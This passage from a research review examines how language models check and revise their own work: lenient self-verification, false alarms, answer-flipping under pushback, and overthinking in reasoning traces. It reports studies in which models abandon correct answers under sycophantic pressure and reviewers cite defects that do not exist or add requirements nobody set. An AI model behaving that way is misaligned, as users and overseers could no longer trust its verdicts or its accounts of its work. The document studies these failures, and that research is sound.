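The most direct evidence comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions and then check their own answers in a fresh context. The checkers accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. To find out whether they were lenient towards all errors or especially towards their own, Jin and colleagues had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had produced them. After the researchers adjusted for each checker's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, all six models were more lenient towards their own errors, with odds of accepting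 a wrong answer between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the checker had produced it.

When the models answered the same question again without seeing their first attempt, they still repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases. Even after five rounds of checking and revision, the loop had corrected no more than 6% of the answers that started out wrong. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of them were still wrong and had the checker's approval.

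A narrower check worked better. Jin and colleagues took cases where the hidden second attempt disagreed with the first answer, and turned each disagreement into a single question about what the image showed. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted, but also 12% of the correct ones. For the clinical note about the fall in March, the equivalent question would be "Does the record date the fall anywhere else?" instead of "Is March the right start date?" Jin and colleagues did not test the method on text, and it depends on the source containing something that distinguishes the two answers.

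In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks of maths, logic and factual knowledge. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 70% of all answers are correct and 80% of accepted answers are correct, the gain is ten percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. The more similar the drafter's and checker's answers were, the smaller the gain. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family.

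The pattern holds at least partly for stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's work on difficult maths, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own responses. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, regardless of which model wrote it, so its leniency had little to do with a shared blind spot.

A checker can also adopt the drafter's reading from the draft. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined reviews in which a critic had wrongly endorsed a solution, and found that in 85% to 100% of them the critic had accepted the proposer's framing without checking it. A drafter's interpretation of an ambiguous sentence is one such framing. If a draft opens by stating that the patient fell in March, a checker can confirm that the rest is consistent with that statement without ever rereading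 the ambiguous sentence it was based on.

### Faults that are not there

Checkers also reject correct work, some much more often than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, reports a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a maths benchmark and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A specialised maths checker in the same review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In the two-state model, a checker like the first tends to leave *b* too low, and one like the second can push *a* too high.

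In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer criticised a solution to a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17, wrongly arguing that the count had to be smaller. In response, the drafter changed the answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in the same experiments had the opposite fault, and often restated a solution in polished language before declaring it correct.

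A checker that finds a real fault may still misdescribe it. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested reviewers of hardware code and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct modules. An audit of 1,309 correct rejections found that some of the explanations cited defects that did not exist. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly explained the fault in only 41% of the buggy modules. In a revision loop, the reviser works from the explanation, so a wrong explanation can lead it to another wrong reading even when the checker was right to reject the draft.

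False alarms seem to depend on how easily the checker can test its objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found almost no invented objections in visual puzzles, but in programming problems critics sometimes traced the code incorrectly and based objections on their mistakes. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, self-revision spoiled up to 13.25% of all items on reasoning questions, but at most 2.1% on logic puzzles, which are easy to check. Objections to a reading of an ambiguous sentence are rarely that easy to check.

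Ambiguity also makes it harder to tell what counts as a false alarm. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected correct programs by adding requirements that weren't in the specification, though according to the paper, its scoring may penalise a reviewer for adopting another plausible interpretation of the specification. A checker that objects to Reading A of the clinical note could likewise be adopting another plausible interpretation. The objection is an error if a guideline supports A, but if nothing in the record decides between the readings, the checker has found a real ambiguity and misreported it as a mistake.

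### A fresh context or a different model

Developers can separate the checker from the drafter by giving it a new context, a different model or both. A fresh context alone has produced mixed results. In *DEEPPRESENTER*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking slides with the same model, Gemini 3 Pro. Over 300 runs, a critic working in an isolated context reported 308 layout defects, compared with 212 when the agent checked its own work as it went. For rendering faults, such as blank slides, the counts were 101 and 43. These counts don't show how many of the reported defects were real, but training a smaller model on the critic's feedback did improve its slides.

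*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found less benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and Song used it to plant five errors in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors found. A fresh session scored 28.6% and a review in the original session scored 27.1%, not a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session.

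An isolated checker may also lack the line or guideline that settles an ambiguous passage. It should therefore receive the source and the conventions, even if it doesn't see the drafter's reasoning.

Different models find different errors. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. On the tutorials, the materials most like ordinary documents, every reviewer from another company outscored every same-model review. But a single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better overall than one by Claude in a fresh session. The study also has weaknesses. An automatic matcher decided which errors a reviewer had found, and the records of the same-model reviews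 lack the raw outputs.

The new reviewers also raised new false alarms. Song attributed about 9% of their unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. Usually the reviewer had claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. Models from different companies are not fully independent, either. *Checking the Checkers* found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their combined votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

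All of these experiments used planted errors or questions with known answers. On an ambiguous note, a different model may prefer a different reading. Suppose one model reads a note as A 95% of the time, and another reads it as A only 10% of the time. Suppose also that the checker objects whenever its reading differs from the draft, and that the reviser always complies. If the first model is the checker, then *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.95, and the long-run share of A is 0.95. If the second model is the checker, then *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, and the share is 0.10. The drafter's preference has no effect after the first round. Whether changing the checker helps therefore depends on which reading, if any, the note supports.

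## Why a reviser abandons a reading it had reason to keep

A checker's objection changes the draft only if the reviser acts on it. The reviser in effect decides whether the current answer is open to change and, if so, what to write instead. Separating these two decisions helps explain why models of similar accuracy can behave so differently in a loop.

### Reopening an answer and replacing it

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured the two decisions on maths problems and graduate-level science questions. Models either reviewed their own answers once or debated, with three agents reading one another's answers over five rounds. The researchers counted an answer as reopened whenever it changed. This is a rough measure, because answers can also change by chance. They then sorted the responses into four outcomes:

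- a correct answer stays the same
- a wrong answer stays the same
- a wrong answer becomes correct
- a wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer

Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, between 53% and 94% of answer changes ended on a wrong answer. The frequency of changes varied far more. GPT-4.1 changed its answer four to eight times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions, although the two started with similar accuracy. In debates on hard maths problems, for example, the rates were 9.15% and 1.26%. The difference may come from training, but the experiment didn't isolate a cause.

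The four outcomes don't separately list the case that matters most here, in which a correct answer becomes wrong. Nilayam and colleagues included it in the fourth outcome and put it at under 2% of changes, which doesn't fit their other figures. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to the science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and 34% of those changes ended on the correct answer. That alone would have raised accuracy by 7.4 points. But accuracy fell by 2.0 points, so GPT-4.1 must have changed correct answers to wrong ones on 9.4% of the questions, or in about 43% of its changes.

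The 53–94% range doesn't apply to a passage with two readings. A maths problem has many wrong answers, so a reviser that rightly rejects one can easily replace it with another. A reviser that gives up Reading A of the clinical note can only move to Reading B, unless it records the uncertainty. The result then depends almost entirely on which drafts it decides to reopen. If 70% of drafts had the correct reading and the reviser reopened drafts without regard to which were correct, 70% of its changes would replace a correct reading with a wrong one.

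### What "Are you sure?" does

Sometimes asking a model to review its answer is enough to make it reconsider. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They tested OpenAI's o1-preview, o1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three small Llama models, all from 2024 or earlier, and added DeepSeek when they published the study in 2025.

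Every model lost accuracy. The strongest did best, but o1-preview still overturned 13.2% of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B overturned 58.8% of its correct answers, and its accuracy before and after implies that it also changed about 67% of its wrong ones. These two rates add up to about 1.26, which is above the alternation threshold of 1. None of the single-round results discussed earlier exceeded that threshold.

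GPT-3.5 Turbo oscillated when the researchers questioned it repeatedly in one conversation, changing 81.3% of its answers more than six times over ten rounds. With only two possible answers, every change after the first returned it to an answer it had abandoned. The reported accuracies imply that it changed only about 39% of its answers in the first round, but the ten-round result implies an average of at least 57% per round. Repeated questioning therefore seems to have made it more likely to switch, an effect that a model assuming constant switching rates can't capture.

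Zhang and colleagues studied how answers formed inside the Llama models using a tuned lens, a tool that translates the model's state at each layer into scores for possible next words. They compared the scores for the correct and incorrect answers layer by layer. The favoured answer changed with an average frequency of 14.1% during review, compared with 8.3% when the model first answered. In Llama-3-8B, the neutral question "Are you sure?" produced nearly the same pattern of scores as the denial "You are wrong."

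Another test removed parts of the conversation and measured how much the probability of the model's answer changed. When a model had overturned a correct answer, the review prompt most often had the greatest influence. When it had kept a correct answer, the original question tended to matter more, and the model's first answer was never the most influential part, even though the final answer matched it.

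This suggested a simple remedy, repeating the question after the review prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on four examples, and the GPT models on ten, in which a model keeps its correct answer after a challenge.

| Model | Correct answers overturned: plain review | Question repeated | Fine-tuned | Wrong answers repaired: plain review | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 6.0% | 0% | 29% | 25% |
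| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.0% | 23.1% | 0% | 52% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | 52.8% | 0% | 67% | 2% |

The last two columns, calculated from the reported accuracies, show that fine-tuning stopped all three models from overturning correct answers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B also stopped correcting almost all of their wrong ones. Only GPT-4o still corrected mistakes at nearly its earlier rate. A reviser that had learned only to keep its answers would be no use when the checker had found the line in the note that settles the date.

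A text pipeline could do the equivalent of repeating the question by putting the source passage and any guideline after the checker's comments. This study did not test that on ambiguous passages, and repeating the question produced only a small gain for Llama.

How readily a model changes an answer also depends on who seems to have written it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) kept a wrong claim identical to the byte and changed only its label. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from outside than when it was presented as their own thought. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. The claims were all wrong, so the result doesn't show whether the label also makes models reject correct claims. But a developer who moves a draft from the model's own turn into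 a user message may unintentionally change how often the model switches answers.

### Writing afresh instead of repairing

A person who revises an answer usually keeps most of it and fixes what looks wrong. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested whether models do the same. People and five models answered a question, then saw the answer again and could keep or change it. One task was to choose which of four explanations matched an answer to a maths problem. Another was to guess a film review's rating from 1 to 10.

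On average, people improved at both tasks. Their accuracy on the maths task rose from 83% to 88%, and they changed answers less often than the models, with a larger share of their changes being improvements. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, and their first guesses at the film ratings were worse on average than the models', so they had more room to improve there.

For the models, Tao and colleagues added a comparison in which each model answered the question a second time without seeing its first attempt. On the maths task, seeing the first attempt made no significant difference for four of the five models and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly worse. On film ratings, it made all five worse. The researchers conclude that the models were generating new answers influenced by the first, rather than finding and fixing errors.

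The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. On the maths task, models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as correct ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the models could detect errors. But some of this difference would appear even if the models answered again without checking their earlier answer, because a model is unlikely to repeat an answer it rarely gives. The prompt, which asked models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, also affected the results. When the researchers instead told models to revise the film ratings only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

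The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-5.2 also failed to improve on the maths task, going from 84.2% to 83.1%. More revisions didn't help either. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised up to five times, almost all of the change came in the first revision.

The clinical note shows what this would mean for a 70/30 passage. Let *r* be the chance that a round reopens the entry, and suppose the reviser then writes a new one that follows Reading A 70% of the time. The switching rates become

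*a* = 0.3*r* and *b* = 0.7*r*.

The long-run share of A is 70% for any nonzero *r*, but *r* controls how quickly the first draft's influence fades. If *r* is 1, as in the earlier example of fresh redrafting, an entry that starts on A has a 70% chance of being on A after one round. If *r* is 0.1, it still has an 88% chance after five rounds.

This matters most when the drafter had information that the reviser lacks. Suppose the drafter is given the nearest-event guideline and chooses Reading A in 95% of its drafts, while the reviser isn't given the guideline and chooses A only 70% of the time. A single round of fresh generation then cuts the share of correct entries from 95% to 70%, because the reviser replaces the drafter's informed choice with its own default without having found anything wrong with Reading A.

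However, fresh generation can't make the share of A alternate, because the two rates add up to *r*, which is never more than 1. For the share to alternate, something has to push the reviser towards whichever reading the draft doesn't have, and a checker's argument can do that.

### Arguments for the other answer

A challenge alone can make a model change its answer. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos, 2025) cites the earlier FlipFlop experiment, in which models flipped 46% of their answers on average and lost about 17% in accuracy. Unlike a bare challenge, a checker usually gives the model a reason to change its answer.

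In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how often models abandon correct answers after reading an argument for a wrong one, without overt social pressure. They had models write arguments of one to ten sentences for wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In a fresh session, a model answered a question. If it was right, it read an argument for a wrong option and answered again. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%. Longer arguments made little difference on average.

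Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 18.7. In the relabelling experiment, models were less likely to correct claims presented as their own, so in both cases they gave more weight to text that appeared to be theirs. In a loop where one model drafts and checks, the reviser's prompt may attribute both the draft and the objection to the same model, and neither study shows which the reviser would favor.

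The most persuasive wrong arguments tended to come from the models that were hardest to persuade. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the most effective argument for each question, GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of them, the largest share of any model. Using these arguments raised the average flip rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. A stronger checker's mistaken objections may therefore be harder to resist, even if it makes fewer of them.

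Flip rates also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary maths to 80.8% in moral disputes. The researchers suggest that plausible counterarguments are easier to build for questions that involve interpretation. If so, models should also flip often on ambiguous text. The study can't confirm this, because each question had an official answer, each model faced only one challenge, and the researchers didn't test whether good arguments could correct wrong answers.

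A model is more likely to abandon an answer when it is uncertain. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled seven models' answers to each question 50 or 100 times, then offered a randomly chosen wrong alternative. Models switched more often when their samples had disagreed, by an average of 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points depending on the subject. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its samples had agreed and 77.2% when they had disagreed.

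A passage with a 70/30 split between two readings would belong with the uncertain questions. But Guo and colleagues studied gaps in knowledge, and a model can find a sentence ambiguous even when it has all the relevant knowledge. More knowledge might settle an economics question, but it wouldn't supply a date missing from a clinical note.

### Separating pressure from instability

A raw flip rate counts every change of answer, including those that would have happened if the researchers had only repeated the question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore ran each test twice, once showing the model a question, its earlier answer, a line of pushback and a request for a final answer, and once leaving out the pushback. The difference between the two flip rates is the effect of the pushback.

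Huang and Zhang asked eleven models, including several of the strongest of 2026, to judge whether the action in each of 240 short moral accounts was wrong or acceptable. In one account, someone pours water on a wound to clean it. Huang and Zhang didn't treat either verdict as correct, so their task is the closest in these experiments to reading an ambiguous passage.

Each model first judged every account 21 times. On accounts where at least four samples disagreed with the majority, a user's fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger than on accounts where every sample agreed. For a mild objection that named no alternative, the difference was 36.5 points. A passage that a model reads as A 70% of the time would fall in the group with larger effects. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 25.5 points across all the accounts, but by 91.7 points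 on the ten where its verdicts were most evenly split.

Some recent models hardly changed their verdicts. Claude Opus 5 showed no such effect even on near-even accounts, and GPT-6 Astra changed its usual verdict only twice in 24,000 trials. Language models therefore do not inevitably give way under pressure, although a single line of pushback is a weaker test than a detailed objection from a checker.

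A model's sensitivity to an opposing opinion was almost useless for predicting its sensitivity to a bare objection. The opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, but the objection "I don't think your answer is right" raised it by only 4.7. A developer who tests a reviser with "Are you sure?" may therefore learn little about how it will respond to a checker that proposes a specific alternative.

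The experiment also limits how much of revision fresh generation can explain. Huang and Zhang examined cases where the earlier answer was the model's own minority verdict. If the models had ignored that answer and generated a new one, they would have switched 79% of the time, but without any pushback they switched only about 33% of the time. The earlier answer thus made them less likely to switch, which corresponds to an *r* of roughly 0.4 in the calculation for the clinical note.

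In nine of ten models, an opposing opinion raised the rate of switching from the minority verdict to the majority one by 32.5 to 76.8 points, and its wording made little difference. Huang and Zhang see this mostly as a return to the model's usual answer, not as deference to the user. That return could easily do harm in a revision loop. If a drafter notices the January fall that the model usually overlooks and correctly chooses Reading B, a request for review may change the entry to Reading A, the model's usual reading.

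Tests on arithmetic problems showed that models can change an answer for different reasons. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem and gave up wrong answers far more readily than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new work, and when faced with an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Sonnet could check the objection by recalculating, but rereading an ambiguous sentence may only confirm that both interpretations are possible.

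### When both objections are sound

An argument for a wrong answer in maths contains a mistake that a careful reviser could find, but an argument about an ambiguous passage may not. In the clinical note, the nearest-event guideline supports Reading A. Reading B is also reasonable, because a clinician who mentions a new drug is likely to record when the patient started it, and March is the only date in the sentence.

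Suppose the two readings begin with even odds, the guideline favours A by four to one, and the argument about clinicians favours B by two to one. If the arguments are independent, a reviser that considers both should multiply the odds, which leaves A ahead by two to one whichever argument comes first. But a reviser that considers only the latest objection will move to B after the argument about clinicians, then return to A after the one about the guideline. Each move follows from the latest argument, but the reviser wrongly discards the argument it accepted in the previous round. Anthropic's template creates this risk because it passes on only the latest feedback.

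None of these experiments gave a model alternating arguments for two defensible readings over several rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeatedly changed its answers, which shows that oscillation can happen, but it was an old model answering factual questions, and it received no arguments. The moral accounts support a narrower claim, that many models are easiest to persuade when they are nearly evenly split. The film ratings also called for judgement, and revision made those predictions worse even without any outside argument. The results from maths, science and general knowledge only suggest what might happen with ambiguous text, because one side of each dispute was wrong.

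The most direct evidence on ambiguous requests partly shows the opposite problem. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash writing, planning and coding tasks that allowed several interpretations, then explained which one they meant. The models often kept parts of the wrong interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clear information came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, and the order of information can affect a model in other ways, so the early interpretation may not explain the whole gap.

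A reviser can switch readings too easily and still leave traces of the old one. Lin and colleagues found the most traces in their coding tasks, probably because an early assumption shapes many parts of a program. An extraction agent could likewise change the start date to March but leave a summary that puts the start of treatment at some unknown later time. The checker would then have a real contradiction to report, and the reviser could resolve it by returning to the reading it had just abandoned.

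## How longer deliberation can displace a good first reading

A model can also abandon a good reading before its draft reaches any checker. Reasoning models write out their working, called a trace, before they answer, and they often reconsider earlier conclusions in it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as traces get longer and then falls. But hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

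### Forcing an answer partway through

To measure the effect of further reasoning, researchers need to know what the model would have answered earlier. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a common method, in which the researcher cuts the reasoning trace after a step, adds the marker that ends the model's thinking, and makes the model answer immediately. Repeating this after every step gives a sequence of answers, starting with the model's answer without any reasoning.

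Suppose the nearest-event guideline supports Reading A of the clinical note, and the model's forced answers after steps 0 to 5 follow A, A, B, A, B and B. The model starts with the correct entry and last gives it after step 3, so step 4 is where to look for the cause of the final switch to B. The checker would receive only the final entry, which follows B.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, instead collected the answers that models write in their own traces with phrases such as "the answer is X". This avoids interrupting the model but misses any answer the model never wrote down.

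Both methods compare answers with a known correct one, which a maths problem has but an ambiguous passage may lack. If context or a convention settles what the passage means, the reading it supports can serve as the correct answer. Otherwise, forced answers can still show that the reading changed, but not that a correct reading was lost.

### What larger reasoning budgets do

*When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, April 2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The researchers set limits of 500 to 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a model tried to finish early, the researchers added "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the limit, they forced an answer. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000.

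They also compared the number of correct answers the model lost with the number of wrong answers it corrected. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they report 0.22 losses per correction at 1,000 tokens, 1.09 at 7,000 and 7.55 at 16,000. This ratio doesn't give the chance that a correct answer will be lost, and the counts don't fit the accuracy figures. Losses outnumbered corrections at 7,000 tokens, so accuracy should have been falling by then, but the reported accuracy kept rising until 12,000. The later fall of 0.9 points equals only about half a problem out of 60.

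They also manually reviewed 80 randomly chosen cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer in its trace and rejected it. In one counting problem, for example, it found the correct answer, 220, then changed it to 198 after reasoning that it might have overcounted. In another 16 cases, the model tried a different method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 its reasoning became repetitive or unfocused. The 67.5% is a share of the cases in which the model lost a correct answer, not of all the correct answers it found.

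The added "Wait" may have caused some of these losses, much as "Are you sure?" made models change answers in the self-correction experiments. Zhou, Ling and colleagues therefore looked at 312 traces that passed 8,000 tokens without prompting. Accuracy also fell with length in these traces, but the longer ones may have come from harder problems.

### How often a trace loses a correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer* (June 2026), Caldarella, Talon and colleagues separated wasteful reasoning from harmful reasoning. They cut each reasoning trace at every line break and added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to force an answer at that point. They called overthinking verbose if the model reached a correct answer and kept it, and harmful if a forced answer was correct at some point but the final answer was wrong. They studied five models that reason about images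 on six benchmarks, and two models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text.

The text results cover AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Correct without reasoning | Correct after the full trace | Correct at some cut | Correct at some cut, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
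| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Reasoning helped in every row, even though the models abandoned many correct answers along the way. But the last column probably overstates the harm, because a model with many chances to answer will sometimes be right by luck. Qwen3's GPQA traces, for example, averaged about 125 steps. The overstatement would be worse for a passage with two readings. If a trace produced five answers that each picked a reading at random, it would count as harmful overthinking 47% of the time, even though the model never had a reason to prefer either reading.

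Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation. Lucky answers should be more common when there are only a few options, but they found harmful overthinking in 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. The two groups contained different questions, though, so luck may still explain part of the result.

A November study found much smaller losses. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, made a 1.5-billion-parameter model give an answer every 512 tokens while it solved maths problems. They took 379 traces at the first point where the forced answer was correct and had the model continue each one four times. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended on a wrong answer. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses came mostly from a few problems. When the original trace had ended wrong, the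 new continuations kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time. Across six models of up to 8 billion parameters, about 2% to 4% of traces had a correct answer early and a wrong one at the end.

Zhou, Rong and Lin also explain why accuracy can fall with length even if no answer gets worse. Suppose four traces are running and three have the correct answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the unfinished traces drops from 75% to 50%. This happened with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points, but the traces that kept going improved by 8.5 points. The same effect could explain the decline in the 312 unprompted traces, but not the decline in the main AIME experiment, which kept every problem running at every budget.

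Their last experiment shows that a wrong answer in the middle of a trace may be temporary. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a false statement that it had made an error and that the answer was a different number. When the model had to answer immediately, only 32.2% of its answers were correct, but when it could continue, 93.6% of its final answers were correct. A model can recover in maths by reworking the problem, but it can recover the better reading of an ambiguous sentence only if it has some evidence or convention to return to.

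The image tasks are a closer parallel to rereading a sentence. Caldarella and colleagues used another model to compare the last correct point in each harmful trace with its ending. The main causes were misreadings of the image and faulty logic, a category that included changing an answer without new evidence. Calculation mistakes were not the main cause for any combination of model and benchmark. In one case, a model correctly counted six bricks, then misdescribed one side of the picture and changed its answer to five.

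### Uncertainty and repeated reconsideration

In *ReflCtrl* (December 2025), Yan, Sun and colleagues examined what happens just before a model starts to review its work. They split traces into steps at blank lines and classified a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one.

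An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 1,319 grade-school maths problems, which gave 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps. Average entropy was 0.734 in steps just before reflection and 0.599 in other steps. The two groups overlapped heavily. If both were normally distributed, a random step from just before reflection would have higher entropy than a random other step only about 61% of the time. Harder problems may cause both uncertainty and reflection, so the result doesn't prove that uncertainty triggers reflection.

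*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) similarly found higher entropy within reflective sentences, and *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that the most common high-entropy tokens mark uncertainty or a change of direction.

If uncertainty prompts reflection, an ambiguous passage could keep prompting it, because rereading may leave the model just as uncertain. A model that doubts a sum can add the numbers again, and getting the same total gives it a reason to stop. But rereading "started on the drug after the fall in March" doesn't settle whether the fall or the start of the drug was in March.

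If the model had an 80% chance of looking again after each reading of the sentence, it would look again four times on average. If each new look gave Reading A 70% of the time, it would have a 42% chance of changing the reading, as in fresh redrafting, so the reading would change about 1.7 times per trace.

Something similar happens when a question lacks a necessary premise. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on such questions. They often noticed the gap early, but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user meant. This resembles reading a clinical note that leaves a date unsettled, where the useful answer is that the record doesn't give the date.

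But a model may not detect the ambiguity. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), an ordinary model given an incomplete geometry problem made assumptions and continued with low entropy. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a test of social bias, traces were longer on average when the context resolved the ambiguity than when it didn't. A drafter could therefore choose Reading B without visible hesitation.

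Reflection does not always affect the answer, either. Yan and colleagues reduced it by altering the model's internal activity at the start of each step. With this change, QwQ-32B, a larger model, used 32.4% fewer tokens on grade-school maths and lost only 0.14 points of accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.84 points on harder maths, so at least some of its reflection was useful.

### Reading across several documents

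*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, August 2025) is the closest of these overthinking studies to ordinary reading. It tested six models on questions that require facts from several documents. To explain why the founder of a fashion label died, for example, a model has to find the founder's name in one document and the cause of death in another.

Human annotators read the traces and marked overthinking by hand. They looked for two signs:

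- The trace included details from the relevant documents that did not help answer the question.
- The trace was repetitive or circular, for example because it checked the same person or relationship more than twice.

They recorded unnecessary visits to other documents separately. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, they marked such visits in 36.7% of traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.7% of traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The other four models fell in between. Each figure comes from at most 80 traces, and the models are now old.

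The label therefore identifies wasteful reading, and a trace could receive it without ever having contained a correct answer. Many wrong answers on MuSiQue were accompanied by overthinking, but difficult questions could cause both the errors and the overthinking. So the 61.7% can't be compared with the loss rates from maths.

The study does suggest why a model might keep rereading. Yadav and colleagues partly blame redundant or ambiguous context for unnecessary visits to documents. These visits were most common on questions that required unstated inferences, where the researchers thought models lacked a clear signal to stop. An ambiguous note may also give a model no clear signal to stop, but the MuSiQue questions had agreed answers, and the annotators didn't track changes of interpretation.

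### When "some" stops meaning "not all"

Everyday uses of "some" give more direct evidence about readings. A listener who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be literally true if they all did. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026), Kou, Yang and colleagues asked models whether the speaker of such a sentence believed "not all", and made them answer at successive points in their reasoning traces.

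Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading 35.8% of the time with no reasoning and 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning, but only 1.1% at the end of its trace. In 67.4% of traces, it gave the everyday reading when cut off early and the literal one at the end. Thinking made 30 of 40 open models, and GPT-5, read "some", "or" or both more literally. DeepSeek-V4 moved the other way, and the direction for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

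The literal reading isn't a reasoning error, since the sentence allows both readings. But the question was what the speaker believed, and the everyday reading is usually more likely to capture that. Kou and colleagues conclude that the models used their extra reasoning to check what the sentence strictly implied. An agent that read "some of the tests failed" this way might record that all of them could have failed. The result shows that one reading displaced another, but not whether individual traces switched back and forth.

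### When more reasoning helps

In the same experiments, thinking improved other kinds of interpretation. If someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", the reader has to connect the reply to the question to see that it means no. On one set of indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points. It also made the model better at recognising what a sentence presupposes.

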